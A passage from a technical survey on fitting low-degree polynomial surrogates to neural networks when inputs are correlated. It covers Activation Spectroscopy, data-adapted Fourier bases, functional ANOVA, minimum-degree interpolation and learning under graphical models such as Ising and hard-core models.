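
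For about the first 1,000 training steps, the error was the same on the real images and their Gaussian copies, so the network was using only the average brightness of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels. After that, the error fell lower on the real images, so the network must have learned to use structure in them that involves more than two pixels at a time. Bardone and colleagues found the same sequence with CelebA, a set of face photographs. They also cite earlier work that found this order of learning in image classifiers and in models that predict the next word.

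Their theoretical results suggest why the additional structure comes later. They analyse artificial data that look like Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions except along two directions. The first direction has larger variance, which can be detected from pairwise statistics. The second has the same variance as the noise but a non-Gaussian distribution, which can be detected only from higher-order statistics. A simple denoiser needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$ to find the first direction, but at least on the order of $d^3$ to find the second. If the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, a number proportional to $d$ is enough for both.

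This matters for surrogates fitted to Gaussian inputs, like those of Belrose and Rigg. Early in training, a network responds to real data much as it does to a Gaussian copy, so a surrogate's error on the copy is probably a reasonable estimate of its error on real data. Later in training, the two errors can differ substantially. The density-ratio bound gives no useful limit on the error on real data, because any finite set of images has probability 0 under a Gaussian distribution, which makes the ratio infinite.

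The diffusion experiments compare how well a network performs on two kinds of input. They don't measure how closely a polynomial matches the network. A direct test would fit polynomials of increasing degree to a trained network by regression on real inputs, then report the $R^2$ for each degree on held-out real inputs. None of the surrogate methods described earlier includes this test. A high $R^2$ at degree 2 or 3 would show that hard distributions are not a practical problem for that network and dataset. A low $R^2$ would be harder to interpret, because a cubic polynomial in 784 pixels has far more coefficients than there are images to fit it on, so regression can miss an accurate polynomial even if one exists.

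## What the coefficients mean when the inputs are correlated

A polynomial can match a network on all the data and still be a misleading explanation of it. When inputs are correlated, different products of inputs can have the same value on every string in the data, so the data can't determine which product should get the coefficient.

### Different products with the same values

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) gives an example with five bits in which only four strings occur in the data. In the table, + stands for 1 and − for −1, and the third column is the product of the first two bits.

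| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| + | − | − | − | − | + | − |
| − | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| − | − | + | + | + | + | + |

On these rows, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_1x_2$ all equal the output. Both $x_5$ and $x_3x_4$ are always 1, so multiplying by either changes nothing. Eight products therefore equal the output: those over the sets {3}, {4}, {1,2}, {3,5}, {4,5}, {1,2,5}, {1,2,3,4} and {1,2,3,4,5}. Any combination of them whose coefficients add up to 1 fits the data exactly. For example, the degree-1 polynomial $x_3$ and the degree-5 polynomial $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$ fit equally well.

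To obtain unique coefficients, Reing and colleagues set the output to 0 on the other 28 strings. Write $g$ for this *zero extension*. The usual formula for uniform inputs gives

$$\hat g(S) = \frac{1}{32} \sum_{\text{four rows}} f(x)\, \chi_S(x),$$

which is $4/32 = 1/8$ for each of the eight products. The other 24 products agree with the output on two rows and disagree on two, so their coefficients are 0. The eight terms add up to the correct output on the data, but a truncation does not. Keeping only degree 1 leaves $(x_3 + x_4)/8$, which is a quarter of the correct output, although $x_3$ alone would be exact.

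Real datasets leave much more freedom in choosing the coefficients. A quadratic polynomial in 784 black-and-white pixels has 307,721 coefficients, including the constant, and 60,000 images give only 60,000 equations for them. The quadratics that are zero on every image therefore form a space of at least 247,721 dimensions. Adding any nonzero quadratic from this space to a surrogate changes its coefficients but none of its predictions on the data.

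### Activation Spectroscopy

Reing and colleagues developed Activation Spectroscopy (ActSpec), a method for searching for groups of neurons that have a joint effect on the output while avoiding such duplicates.

1. Choose a layer and reduce each neuron's activation to one bit. In all their experiments, each pattern of bits corresponded to a single vector of activations, but they are unsure whether this holds for other networks.
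2. Treat the rest of the network as a function of these bits, and set it to 0 on every pattern that does not occur in the data.
3. Search for large coefficients with the Goldreich-Levin algorithm. It goes through the inputs and decides for each whether to include it in the set. For every partial set, it estimates the total squared coefficient of all the ways to complete it, and drops the partial set if this total is below a threshold.
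4. Before adding a neuron to a set, check whether its bit correlates with the product of any subset of the neurons already there. If it does, record the neuron as redundant and leave it out.

In the five-bit example, the filter always rejects $x_5$, because a constant bit correlates perfectly with the empty product. It also keeps $x_4$ out of any set that contains $x_3$, and $x_3$ out of any set that contains both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Of the eight sets, only {3}, {4} and {1,2} remain.

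Reing and colleagues first tested ActSpec on a function of four bits with known influences. They compared it with eight attribution methods, which give each input a single score, and measured the total variation distance between each method's scores and the true influences. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. On a network trained to compute the function, ActSpec's distance was 0 and the other methods' distances were between 0.03 and 0.11. Adding a fifth input that was always 1 left ActSpec at 0 but raised the others to between 0.17 and 0.48, because they all gave credit to the constant input. With 96 inputs of random noise and 1,000 samples, ActSpec's distance was 0.04 and the best competitor's was 0.25. With 50 samples, the distances were 0.19 and 0.25. Influence is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients, so this measure favours a method that estimates those coefficients.

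On black-and-white MNIST digits, ActSpec picked out the inner bar of the 8 when the task was to tell 0 from 8, and the top bar of the 7 when the task was to tell 7 from 1. When the task included all ten digits, it selected pixels around each digit's outline instead. Two attribution methods highlighted roughly the same pixels in both settings. These results look sensible, but Reing and colleagues judged them by eye. In a hidden layer, networks trained with more dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had smaller sets and more redundant neurons, as one would expect if dropout forces a network to store information in several places.

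The largest test used a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to classify emotions in text. ActSpec found sets of up to four neurons in layer 10. Disabling at least one of the sets changed the classification for 32.4% of 6,400 sentences. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often disabling randomly chosen neurons has the same effect. In 0.96% of cases, disabling a single neuron had a different effect from disabling its group. For example, disabling neuron 700 changed the predicted emotion for one sentence, but disabling it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not. The low rate suggests that such interactions between neurons rarely affected the classification.

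### What carries over from uniform inputs

Reing and colleagues state that the sampling guarantees of the Goldreich-Levin algorithm still hold for the zero extension. This is correct for a single coefficient. With $N$ distinct strings in the data,

$$\hat g(S) = \frac{N}{2^n}\, a_S, \qquad a_S = \text{average of } f(x)\chi_S(x) \text{ over the } N \text{ strings},$$

and $m$ random strings from the data estimate $a_S$ with an error of about $1/\sqrt m$, however many inputs there are.

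But the algorithm also relies on few coefficients being large. If a function outputs $\pm 1$ on every string, its squared coefficients sum to 1, so at most 100 coefficients can have size 0.1 or more. The factor $N/2^n$ is about $2^{-768}$ for 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so any usable threshold has to apply to the averages $a_S$. By Parseval's identity, the squares of these averages sum to $2^n/N$, which is 8 in the five-bit example and about $2^{768}$ for the images. Each constant input doubles the number of large averages, because including it in a product doesn't change the average.

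The threshold also loses its power to narrow the search. Suppose the search has decided on the first $k$ inputs. Write $y$ for their values and $z$ for the values of the rest. The total squared coefficient for a partial set $S$ is

$$\sum_{T} \hat g(S \cup T)^2 = \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}_y[g(y,z)\chi_S(y)]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $T$ runs over sets of the remaining inputs. If no two data strings have the same $z$, the inner average has at most one nonzero term, and squaring it removes the sign $\chi_S(y)$. All $2^k$ partial sets then have exactly the same total, so the threshold keeps all of them or none. Images usually still differ from one another after one deletes many of their pixels, so this can continue for a long time. The redundancy filter removes some of the sets, and the experiments suggest that the search can work in practice, but the guarantee for uniform inputs doesn't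 explain why.

Setting the missing outputs to 0 is also a choice. It is a natural one because it gives the smallest sum of squared coefficients of any function that matches the data. By Parseval's identity, this sum equals the average squared output over all strings, so it is smallest when the missing outputs are 0. However, the network itself does not output 0 on the missing strings.

The convention rules out a short polynomial. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* proves that two functions that differ on a fraction $q$ of all strings must differ in at least $1/q$ Fourier coefficients. The zero extension differs from the constant 0 on at most $N$ of the $2^n$ strings, so it has at least $2^n/N$ nonzero coefficients. The five-bit example has exactly this minimum, which is eight, and the minimum for the 60,000 images is about $2^{768}$. The zero extension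 also cannot have low degree. Since no $a_S$ exceeds 1 in size, the terms up to degree 2 carry at most a fraction $307{,}721 \cdot N/2^{784}$ of the weight, which is less than $10^{-225}$ for these images. This is true even if the network just outputs the value of a single pixel.

Finally, the zero extension gives every distinct string the same weight, however often it occurs. Suppose the first row of the five-bit table accounts for 97% of the data and each of the others for 1%. The average of $f(x)x_1$ over the four distinct rows is 0, but over the data it is 0.96. In random samples from the data, $x_1$ would therefore be almost as good a predictor as $x_3$. This problem is especially likely in hidden layers, because many different inputs can produce the same pattern of bits.

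### Bases adapted to the data distribution

Instead of changing the function, one can keep the data distribution and replace the products with functions that are orthogonal under it. Zhang (2019), in *Intelligible Models for Learning Categorical Data via Generalized Fourier Spectrum*, constructs such a basis for any distribution in which no input is completely determined by earlier ones. Put the inputs in some order, and let $m_i$ and $s_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of $x_i$ given the inputs before it. Then define

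$$\varphi_i(x) = \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}, \qquad \varphi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} \varphi_i(x).$$

We can average $\varphi_S\varphi_T$ one input at a time, starting with the last. An input in both $S$ and $T$ contributes a factor of 1, because $\varphi_i^2$ has conditional mean 1, while an input in only one of them makes the average 0, because $\varphi_i$ has conditional mean 0. The functions $\varphi_S$ are therefore orthogonal, and Parseval's identity holds for the data distribution. Each coefficient is the average of $f\varphi_S$ over the data.

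However, the coefficients depend on the order of the inputs. Take two unbiased bits that agree 90% of the time, so that the average of $x_1x_2$ is 0.8, and let $f = x_1 + x_2$. With $x_1$ first, $\varphi_1 = x_1$ and $\varphi_2 = (x_2 - 0.8x_1)/0.6$, so

$$f = 1.8\,\varphi_1 + 0.6\,\varphi_2.$$

The variance of $f$ is $3.24 + 0.36 = 3.6$, and $\varphi_1$ accounts for 90% of it. If we put $x_2$ first in the ordering instead, $x_2$ accounts for 90%, even though $f$ is symmetric in the two bits.

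An input can even get credit for a function that doesn't depend on it. With $x_1$ first, the function $f = x_2$ becomes $0.8\varphi_1 + 0.6\varphi_2$, which assigns 64% of the variance to $x_1$. Heidari and Khardon (2025), in *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations*, point out the same loss of sparsity in their version of this basis. They also show that if the dependence between inputs is too strong or too complicated, the coefficients of a single input bit can have absolute values with an exponentially large sum.

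Zhang proved that if each $h_i$ depends only on $x_i$, and the products of the $h_i$ are orthogonal to one another and to the constant 1, then the inputs must be independent. Orthogonality to 1 means that every product of different $h_i$ has average 0, and that each $h_i$ is a rescaled copy of $x_i$ minus its mean. Independent bits with the same means give the same averages, and these averages determine the whole distribution, so the inputs are independent. With correlated inputs, we have to give up orthogonality, the product form or the dependence of each term on its own inputs alone.

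Zhang also works out the coefficients for the majority of three bits that form a chain. The first bit is fair, and each later bit copies the one before it, flipping it with some probability. The table gives the coefficients for a flip probability of 0.1.

| Basis | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, uniform inputs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Adapted, order 1, 2, 3 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
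| Adapted, order 3, 2, 1 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.82 | −0.18 |

Majority is symmetric in its inputs, but in the adapted basis the first bit in the order gets 67% of the variance and the last gets 0.4%. Deleting the three-way term from either adapted expansion leaves the same polynomial, $0.1x_1 + 0.82x_2 + 0.1x_3$, which is also the best linear approximation on the data, with a mean squared error of 0.03. Written in terms of the bits themselves, it has its largest coefficient on the middle bit. The same accurate surrogate can therefore make any of the three inputs look most important, depending on how one writes it.

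Adapted bases have an advantage when searching for large coefficients. Heidari and Khardon extend the search to any distribution with a known Bayesian network, a model that gives each input's probability in terms of a few earlier inputs. Their algorithm samples the early inputs, completes the string twice independently, and evaluates the function on both results. If the Bayesian network is accurate, every string the algorithm evaluates follows the data distribution. The algorithm returns at most $4/\theta^2$ sets when looking for coefficients of size $\theta$ or more, so at most 400 for $\theta = 0.1$. With the zero extension, the number of sets has no such limit. But the algorithm requires a good model of the inputs, which is hard to build for images or text.

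### Functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA avoids choosing an order. It writes a function as a sum of components $f_A$, one for each set of inputs $A$, where $f_A$ depends only on the inputs in $A$. Wassily Hoeffding introduced it for independent inputs in 1948, and Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 extended it to dependent ones. They require *hierarchical orthogonality*, which means that each $f_A$ is orthogonal to every function of only some of the inputs in $A$. According to *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), this ensures that the component for a larger set adds only information missing from the components for its subsets.

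For bits, the condition determines each component up to a constant factor. If every combination of values has positive probability, $f_A$ must be a multiple of

$$\psi_A(x) = \frac{\chi_A(x)}{P(x_A)},$$

where $P(x_A)$ is the probability of the values that $x$ gives to the inputs in $A$. When we average $\psi_A$ times a function of fewer inputs, the probabilities cancel. What remains is a plain sum over all settings of the bits in $A$, in which the two values of a missing input cancel each other. For fair independent bits, $P(x_A)$ is constant and the components are the ordinary Fourier terms, as *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes.

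For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with two correlated bits, the components are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each has variance 1, and the remaining 1.6 of the total variance of 3.6 comes from their correlation and cannot be attributed to either bit alone. For the majority of three bits in a chain, the single-bit components are $0.1x_1$, $0.82x_2$ and $0.1x_3$, the same as in the best linear approximation. The functional ANOVA therefore removes the dependence on order, but a symmetric function still gets asymmetric components. The middle bit's larger coefficient reflects its closer agreement with the majority, which it matches 99% of the time, compared with 91% for the other two.

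The formula for $\psi_A$ divides by a probability, so it fails when some combinations never occur, as in the five-bit example. Even when all of them occur, finding the constant factors is difficult because components for overlapping sets are not orthogonal. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls the computation for dependent inputs "a difficult and open problem". Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues give an explicit basis for continuous inputs in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), which reduces the problem to estimating coefficients. They assume the inputs fill a box and their joint density stays above some positive constant throughout it. Photographs are unlikely to satisfy this, since nearly all combinations of pixel values look like noise.

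### Masks and other inputs outside the data

Methods such as SPEX, which fit a polynomial to masks of a single text, avoid the problem of duplicate products. The bits that record which parts to keep are independent by design, so the coefficients are unique. But words in real text depend on one another, and deleting half of them produces text unlike what the network usually receives. Reing and colleagues consider the network's output on uniformly random inputs "practically useless" as evidence of how it normally operates.

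Coefficients measured on such inputs can reflect how the network reacts to damage. For example, suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 to a complete text and 0 to any text with a gap. The score is then an AND of all the parts, so every set of parts gets the same coefficient, as in the discussion of ProxySPEX. A reader might think that all the words interact, although the classifier only detects gaps. The choice of placeholder can also change the coefficients, because replacing an image region with black, grey or blurred pixels defines three different functions.

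One could instead fill the gaps by sampling from the data distribution, given the parts that remain. The inputs then resemble real data, but their correlations affect the explanation again. Suppose a network outputs $x_2$, the two bits agree 90% of the time, and we want Shapley values for the input $(1, 1)$. If we keep only $x_1$ and draw $x_2$ given $x_1$, the average output is 0.8, so $x_1$ gets a Shapley value of 0.4 and $x_2$ gets 0.6. If we draw the missing bit independently, the values are 0 and 1. The first pair of values correctly describes how much each bit helps predict the output, while the second describes which bit the network uses. *Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, 2011) discusses earlier attempts to separate these two kinds of contribution when an input matters only through its correlation with others.

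The main argument for evaluating a network outside the data is that this can separate the effects of inputs that always vary together. If a network computes one of the eight products in the five-bit example, evaluating it on the four data rows cannot show which one, but three other evaluations can. Each uses the all-ones string with one bit flipped, either $x_1$, $x_4$ or $x_5$. The output changes exactly when the product contains the flipped bit, and each of the eight products gives a different pattern of changes. Each test string differs from a data row in a single bit, so these strings are much less artificial than uniformly random ones.

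A network can use an input that is always 1 as an extra offset. If it does, flipping that input changes the output, so an attribution method that gives the input some credit is right about the network. Reing and colleagues treat the credit that attribution methods gave to the constant input in their experiment as a bias, because a constant has no information about the label. But they compared the scores with influences in the target function, so their experiment cannot show whether the scores were misleading or correctly described what the network learned.

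### Which polynomial a network learns

Even when many polynomials fit the data, training produces one particular function. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied which one by withholding part of the input space during training. They then measured each trained network's Fourier coefficients over all strings, including those withheld, and found clear patterns.

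Many networks came close to the *minimum-degree interpolator*, which is the function that matches the training data with the least Fourier weight at the highest degree, with ties broken by the weight at the next degree, and so on down. Only one function fits this definition, because if two different functions had the same weight at every degree, their average would also match the data and have less weight at some degree.

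For example, suppose the target is the majority of three votes, and the first two voters never both vote $-1$ in training. Then $(1 - x_1)(1 - x_2) = 0$ on all the training data, so $x_1x_2$ can be replaced with $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Substituting this into the cubic term of the majority gives

$$\tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3),$$

which has degree 2. It is exact on the training data, but when the first two voters both vote $-1$ and the third votes $+1$, it equals $+1$ instead of $-1$.

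Abbe and colleagues prove that a random-features model, a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as its width and number of inputs grow. The result holds when the target depends on a fixed number of inputs and the activation function meets certain conditions. In such a model, the squared coefficient of a degree-$k$ product in a typical hidden unit shrinks like $d^{-k}$ for $d$ inputs. A high-degree term therefore requires large output weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. ReLU units have a weaker form of this bias. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) studies the same bias for functions whose inputs are not bits.

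Abbe and colleagues mostly used 15 bits in their experiments and averaged over ten runs. In one experiment, the target was $x_0x_1 - 1.25x_1x_2 + 1.5x_2x_0$ and the training strings all had $x_0x_1x_2 = 1$. The product of any two of these three bits then equals the third, so the minimum-degree interpolator is $x_2 - 1.25x_0 + 1.5x_1$. A transformer in which every position can attend to every other learned almost exactly this linear function. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers and wide two-layer networks in a different training regime also moved towards the minimum-degree interpolator, but kept part of the higher-degree terms. They call this "leakage", and large learning rates could increase it.

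Transformers in language models usually have causal attention, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues trained such transformers on 16-bit inputs without position labels. When the target was $x_0x_1$ and $x_0$ was fixed at 1 during training, the networks learned $0.45x_1 + 0.55x_0x_1$ on average. With $x_1$ fixed instead, they learned almost exactly $x_0$. Two of the eight combinations of target bits and fixed bit had leakage of about half, and adding position labels reduced leakage to 0.17 or less in all eight. A network's behavior outside its training data can therefore depend on details of its architecture, which is a good reason not to assume that every network follows the minimum-degree rule.

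The rule also treats duplicate inputs differently from the other methods. All four polynomials in the table below are exact on the five-bit data, but they give different values when $x_4$ differs from $x_3$.

| How the polynomial is chosen | Polynomial | Value at $(1,1,1,-1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero extension | eight terms with coefficient 1/8 | 0 |
| Orthogonalise low degrees first, $x_3$ before $x_4$ | $x_3$ | 1 |
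| Orthogonalise low degrees first, $x_4$ before $x_3$ | $x_4$ | −1 |
| Minimum degree | $\tfrac12 x_3 + \tfrac12 x_4$ | 0 |

A surrogate with the lowest possible degree is therefore not necessarily the minimum-degree interpolator. If a network has learned that interpolator, a surrogate chosen by the same rule will match the network on new inputs too, including those where both are wrong about the target. Otherwise, a perfect fit to the data gives little assurance that the surrogate will match the network on new inputs. For the causal transformer above, the minimum-degree surrogate is $x_1$, which is almost exact when $x_0 = 1$. When $x_0 = -1$, the network outputs about $-0.1x_1$, so the surrogate has a mean squared error of 1.21, compared with 0.01 for the constant 0.

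*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator ignores every input that never varied in training. This is because replacing such an input with its fixed value doesn't change the fit to the training data, but lowers the degree of every term that contained it. A minimum-degree surrogate will therefore predict that changing these inputs has no effect, even if the network has learned to use them.

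The errors can also be very large. Abbe and colleagues consider the parity of $k$ bits when the training strings contain at most $r$ values of $-1$. A polynomial of degree $r$ then fits all the training data exactly, but they prove that its mean squared error in testing exceeds $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$. For the parity of ten bits with $r = 5$, the training strings make up 62% of all strings, and the bound on the error is 15,876. In fully connected networks trained on the parity of 15 bits, lowering $r$ reduced the coefficient of the full parity and shifted weight toward low degrees.

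Changes to training can reduce this bias. In one experiment, the target was a sum of products of three neighbouring bits, with all the bits arranged in a circle, and the training data omitted every string whose first three bits were all $-1$. A transformer had a mean error of 8.14 on the withheld strings. Abbe and colleagues added a penalty whenever reordering the bits of a random string changed the output, which lowered the error to 0.95 and mostly restored the missing cubic term. The penalty requires no labels, but it involves evaluating the network on strings outside the training data. A low-degree surrogate fitted only to the original training data would be the same for the networks trained with and without the penalty, although they behave very differently on the withheld strings.

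## Distributions for which low-degree approximation still holds

Under some distributions, even a small circuit is uncorrelated with every low-degree polynomial, so a theorem for non-uniform inputs has to assume limits on how the inputs depend on one another. The easiest case is independent, biased inputs. Other theorems hold when the dependence is weak or fades with distance, and one holds under strong dependence as long as it appears only in large groups of inputs.

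### Independent inputs with a bias

When the inputs are independent, the adapted basis from the previous section doesn't depend on their order, and it spans the same low-degree polynomials as the ordinary products. Furst and colleagues proved a version of the switching lemma for biased inputs. They used it to show that, for a circuit of depth $d$ with $M$ gates, the weight above degree $k$ in this basis is at most

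$$2M \cdot 2^{-k^{1/(d+2)}/(5b)},$$

where $b$ is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest value of any input. Fair bits have $b = 2$, and an input that is true 1% of the time has $b = 100$. The degree needed for a fixed error grows as $b^{d+2}$, so at depth 2 that one rare input raises the bound about 6 million times.

They also describe a method that is much less sensitive to bias, which Umesh Vazirani found independently. It builds each biased bit from fair ones. For example, the formula

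$$y_1 \vee (\bar y_1 \wedge y_2) \vee (\bar y_1 \wedge \bar y_2 \wedge y_3 \wedge y_4)$$

is true with probability $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16$. Putting such a formula in place of every input gives a circuit on fair bits that is two levels deeper, and the uniform theorem provides a low-degree polynomial for it. To use this polynomial on a biased string, one picks, for each biased bit, a random setting of the fair bits that produces its value. Averaging over these choices gives an ordinary polynomial in the biased bits. Its degree is no higher, because a product of $k$ fair bits involves at most $k$ of the biased ones, and averaging can't increase the mean squared error.

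In 2010, Eric Blais, Ryan O'Donnell and Karl Wimmer removed the dependence on bias from noise-sensitivity bounds. Their method, as restated in *Learning AC0 Under Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues, 2026), draws two independent strings $x$ and $y$ from the product distribution. For a uniform string $z$, let $h(z)$ be the value of $f$ on the string that takes $x_i$ where $z_i = +1$ and $y_i$ where $z_i = -1$. This mixed string follows the product distribution, and flipping $z_i$ replaces its $i$-th value with an independent draw. Re-drawing each input of $f$ with probability $r$ therefore has the same effect as flipping each input of $h$ with probability $r$.

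If $f$ is a halfspace, so is $h$, and if a circuit computes $f$, a circuit of the same size and depth computes $h$. Uniform bounds on noise sensitivity therefore carry over to every product distribution. For a halfspace, Peres's argument bounds the weight above degree $k$ by about $3.4/\sqrt{k}$ for all biases, compared with $2.4/\sqrt{k}$ for fair bits.

### Building correlated inputs from random bits

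A *graphical model* is a distribution in which each input interacts directly only with its neighbours in a graph. The standard example is the *Ising model*,

$$\mu(x) \propto \exp\Bigl(\tfrac12 \sum_{i \ne j} A_{ij} x_i x_j + \sum_i h_i x_i\Bigr),$$

where a positive $A_{ij}$ makes inputs $i$ and $j$ tend to agree and $h_i$ biases input $i$. If all $A_{ij}$ are 0, the inputs are independent.

In the first version of their paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended the method of building inputs from fair bits to such models. The extension requires a *sampler*, which turns random bits $u$ into a string $x$ with distribution $\mu$, and an *inverse*, which takes $x$ and picks a random $u$ that produces it.

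1. If the sampler is a small bounded-depth circuit, then $f$ applied to its output is a bounded-depth circuit in $u$. The uniform theorem gives a low-degree polynomial $g(u)$ close to it.
2. If $x$ follows $\mu$, the inverse returns uniformly random bits. So $g$ applied to the inverse of $x$ is close to $f(x)$ on average.
3. If each bit of the inverse depends on at most $\ell$ inputs, the result has at most $\ell$ times the degree of $g$.

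The last condition is essential. The sampler that outputs $u_1u_2,\ u_2u_3,\ \dots,\ u_{n-1}u_n,\ u_n$ uses at most two random bits for each output, and its output string is uniform. The parity of the outputs equals $u_1$, which has degree 1 in $u$. But parity has degree $n$ in the outputs, because recovering $u_1$ requires all of them.

The first version assumes *strong spatial mixing* to get a local inverse. This means that changing the values at which some inputs are fixed has a negligible effect on inputs far away, so the sampler can ignore inputs farther away than some power of $\log n$. The paper also assumes that the number of inputs within a given radius grows only polynomially with that radius, as it does on a grid. In a random network the number can grow exponentially, and the construction then gives no useful bound on the degree.

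Feng and colleagues removed the growth condition with a different sampler. They illustrate the sampler with the *hard-core model*, in which no two neighbours may both be "on" and a configuration with $m$ inputs on has probability proportional to $\lambda^m$. The sampler starts from a fixed configuration and repeatedly updates the inputs in a fixed order. Each update draws a random mark, which switches the input off with probability $1/(1+\lambda)$. Otherwise the input turns on if all its neighbours are off, and stays off if not.

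To find the final value of one input, we look at its last update. If the mark was "off", we stop. Otherwise, we look up the last updates of at most $\Delta$ neighbours, where $\Delta$ is the maximum number of neighbours in the graph. Each lookup leads on average to at most $\Delta\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ further lookups. This is below 1 exactly when $\lambda < 1/(\Delta-1)$, which is the threshold in the theorem, apart from an arbitrarily small margin. The search then usually ends after about $\log n$ lookups.

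The inverse starts from the given string, runs the same updates in reverse order, and picks marks consistent with the resulting history. This works because the updates are *reversible*, meaning that a history and its reversal are equally likely when the process starts from $\mu$. The sampler starts from a fixed configuration instead, but with high probability the marks alone determine the final string.

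For an Ising model in which all connected pairs interact equally strongly, let $\beta = e^{2A_{ij}}$. If two inputs are connected only to each other and have no bias, they agree with probability $\beta/(1+\beta)$. The table compares the range that Feng and colleagues cover on all graphs with the range where strong spatial mixing holds, which the first version of the other paper covers on graphs with polynomial growth.

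| Model | Feng and colleagues | Strong spatial mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-core | $\lambda < \frac{1}{\Delta-1}$ | $\lambda < \frac{(\Delta-1)^{\Delta-1}}{(\Delta-2)^{\Delta}}$ |
| Hard-core, $\Delta = 4$ | below 0.33 | below 1.69 |
| Ising | $1 - \frac{1}{2\Delta} < \beta < \bigl(1-\frac{1}{2\Delta}\bigr)^{-1}$ | $1 - \frac{2}{\Delta} < \beta < 1 + \frac{2}{\Delta-2}$ |
| Ising, $\Delta = 4$ | 0.875 to 1.14 | 0.5 to 2 |

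With four neighbours, an isolated pair could agree at most 53% of the time in the first column and 67% in the second. Within these ranges, polynomial regression learns AC0 circuits in time $n^{(\log(n/\varepsilon))^{O(d)}}$ from examples drawn from the model. For these models, this confirms Furst and colleagues' conjecture that low-degree fitting works for many natural distributions.

### Eigenfunctions of a Markov chain

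In 2015, Varun Kanade and Elchanan Mossel tried to replace the Fourier basis with the eigenfunctions of a random process that repeatedly picks one input and re-draws it given all the others. Under the uniform distribution, one step multiplies the average value of a product of $k$ bits by $1 - k/n$, so the products are the eigenfunctions and low-degree products change most slowly. For a graphical model, the process also has eigenfunctions orthogonal under $\mu$, and one can try to approximate a stable function by those that change most slowly.

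These eigenfunctions are hard to compute because they belong to a matrix with $2^n$ rows. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Kanade and Mossel assume that a useful basis exists and that the learner can compute it, and it is unclear when this is possible outside highly structured cases such as product distributions. The slow eigenfunctions also need not be low-degree polynomials. Re-drawing $x_i$ replaces it with its average given its neighbours, which is typically a nonlinear function of all of them, so a single step can raise a polynomial's degree.

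### Noise that erases inputs and re-draws them together

Chandrasekaran and colleagues later rewrote their paper around a method that needs neither a sampler nor eigenfunctions. The new version is titled *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes*. They report that GPT-6 Astra produced an initial proof, which they found confusing but which contained the central new connection. They then simplified and strengthened the argument with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and wrote the text themselves.

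The method uses a different kind of noise, which erases each input independently with probability $\delta$ and then redraws all the erased inputs together from $\mu$, given the ones that remain. This is ordinary noise when the inputs are independent, and when they are correlated it still produces only strings that could occur under $\mu$. For example, if two pixels are always equal and only one is erased, it is redrawn with the same value.

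The proof needs a description of high-degree functions that doesn't rely on Fourier coefficients. Let $g$ be orthogonal under $\mu$ to every polynomial of degree below $r$. Any function of fewer than $r$ bits is such a polynomial, so equivalently, the average of $g$ given the values of any fewer than $r$ inputs is 0. Knowing fewer than $r$ inputs doesn't help predict $g$, just as it doesn't help predict the parity of $r$ fair bits.

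We can measure how well the inputs that remain after erasure predict $g$ by the mean square of the best prediction. For independent inputs, this is at most $(1-\delta)^r$ times the mean square of $g$. For dependent inputs, the same rate of decay holds when almost everything is erased, because only the rare cases in which at least $r$ inputs survive contribute. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that when fewer inputs are erased, the rate can fall only to the extent that different inputs provide overlapping information about $g$.

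To limit this overlap they assume a *pinned Poincaré inequality*. For some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, every function $h$ has to satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_i \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(h \mid \text{all inputs except } i)\bigr].$$

The inequality must also hold after any of the inputs are fixed to any possible values, with the sum taken over the inputs that are still free. The inequality means that a function can't vary much overall unless changing single inputs affects it. Independent inputs have $\alpha = 1$. If $\mu$ has two clusters of strings with no path of single-input changes between them, $\alpha$ is 0, because the function that identifies the cluster varies overall but stays the same whenever only one input changes.

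Under this condition alone, the remaining signal is at most $(1-\delta)^{0.23\,\alpha\, r^{\alpha}}$ times the mean square of $g$. If each input also has at most $\Delta$ neighbours, the exponent becomes linear in the degree, $cr$ with

$$c = \left(\frac{1}{e\,(1 + 2\Delta/\alpha)}\right)^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

For $\alpha = 1/2$ and four neighbours, $c$ is about 1/46. Ising models also have a linear exponent if the total interaction strength at each input is bounded, however many neighbours the input has. If the interactions are weak enough, the theory also covers the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which every pair of inputs interacts with a random strength. Sampler constructions that rely on small neighbourhoods cannot handle this model.

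### From noise sensitivity to degree

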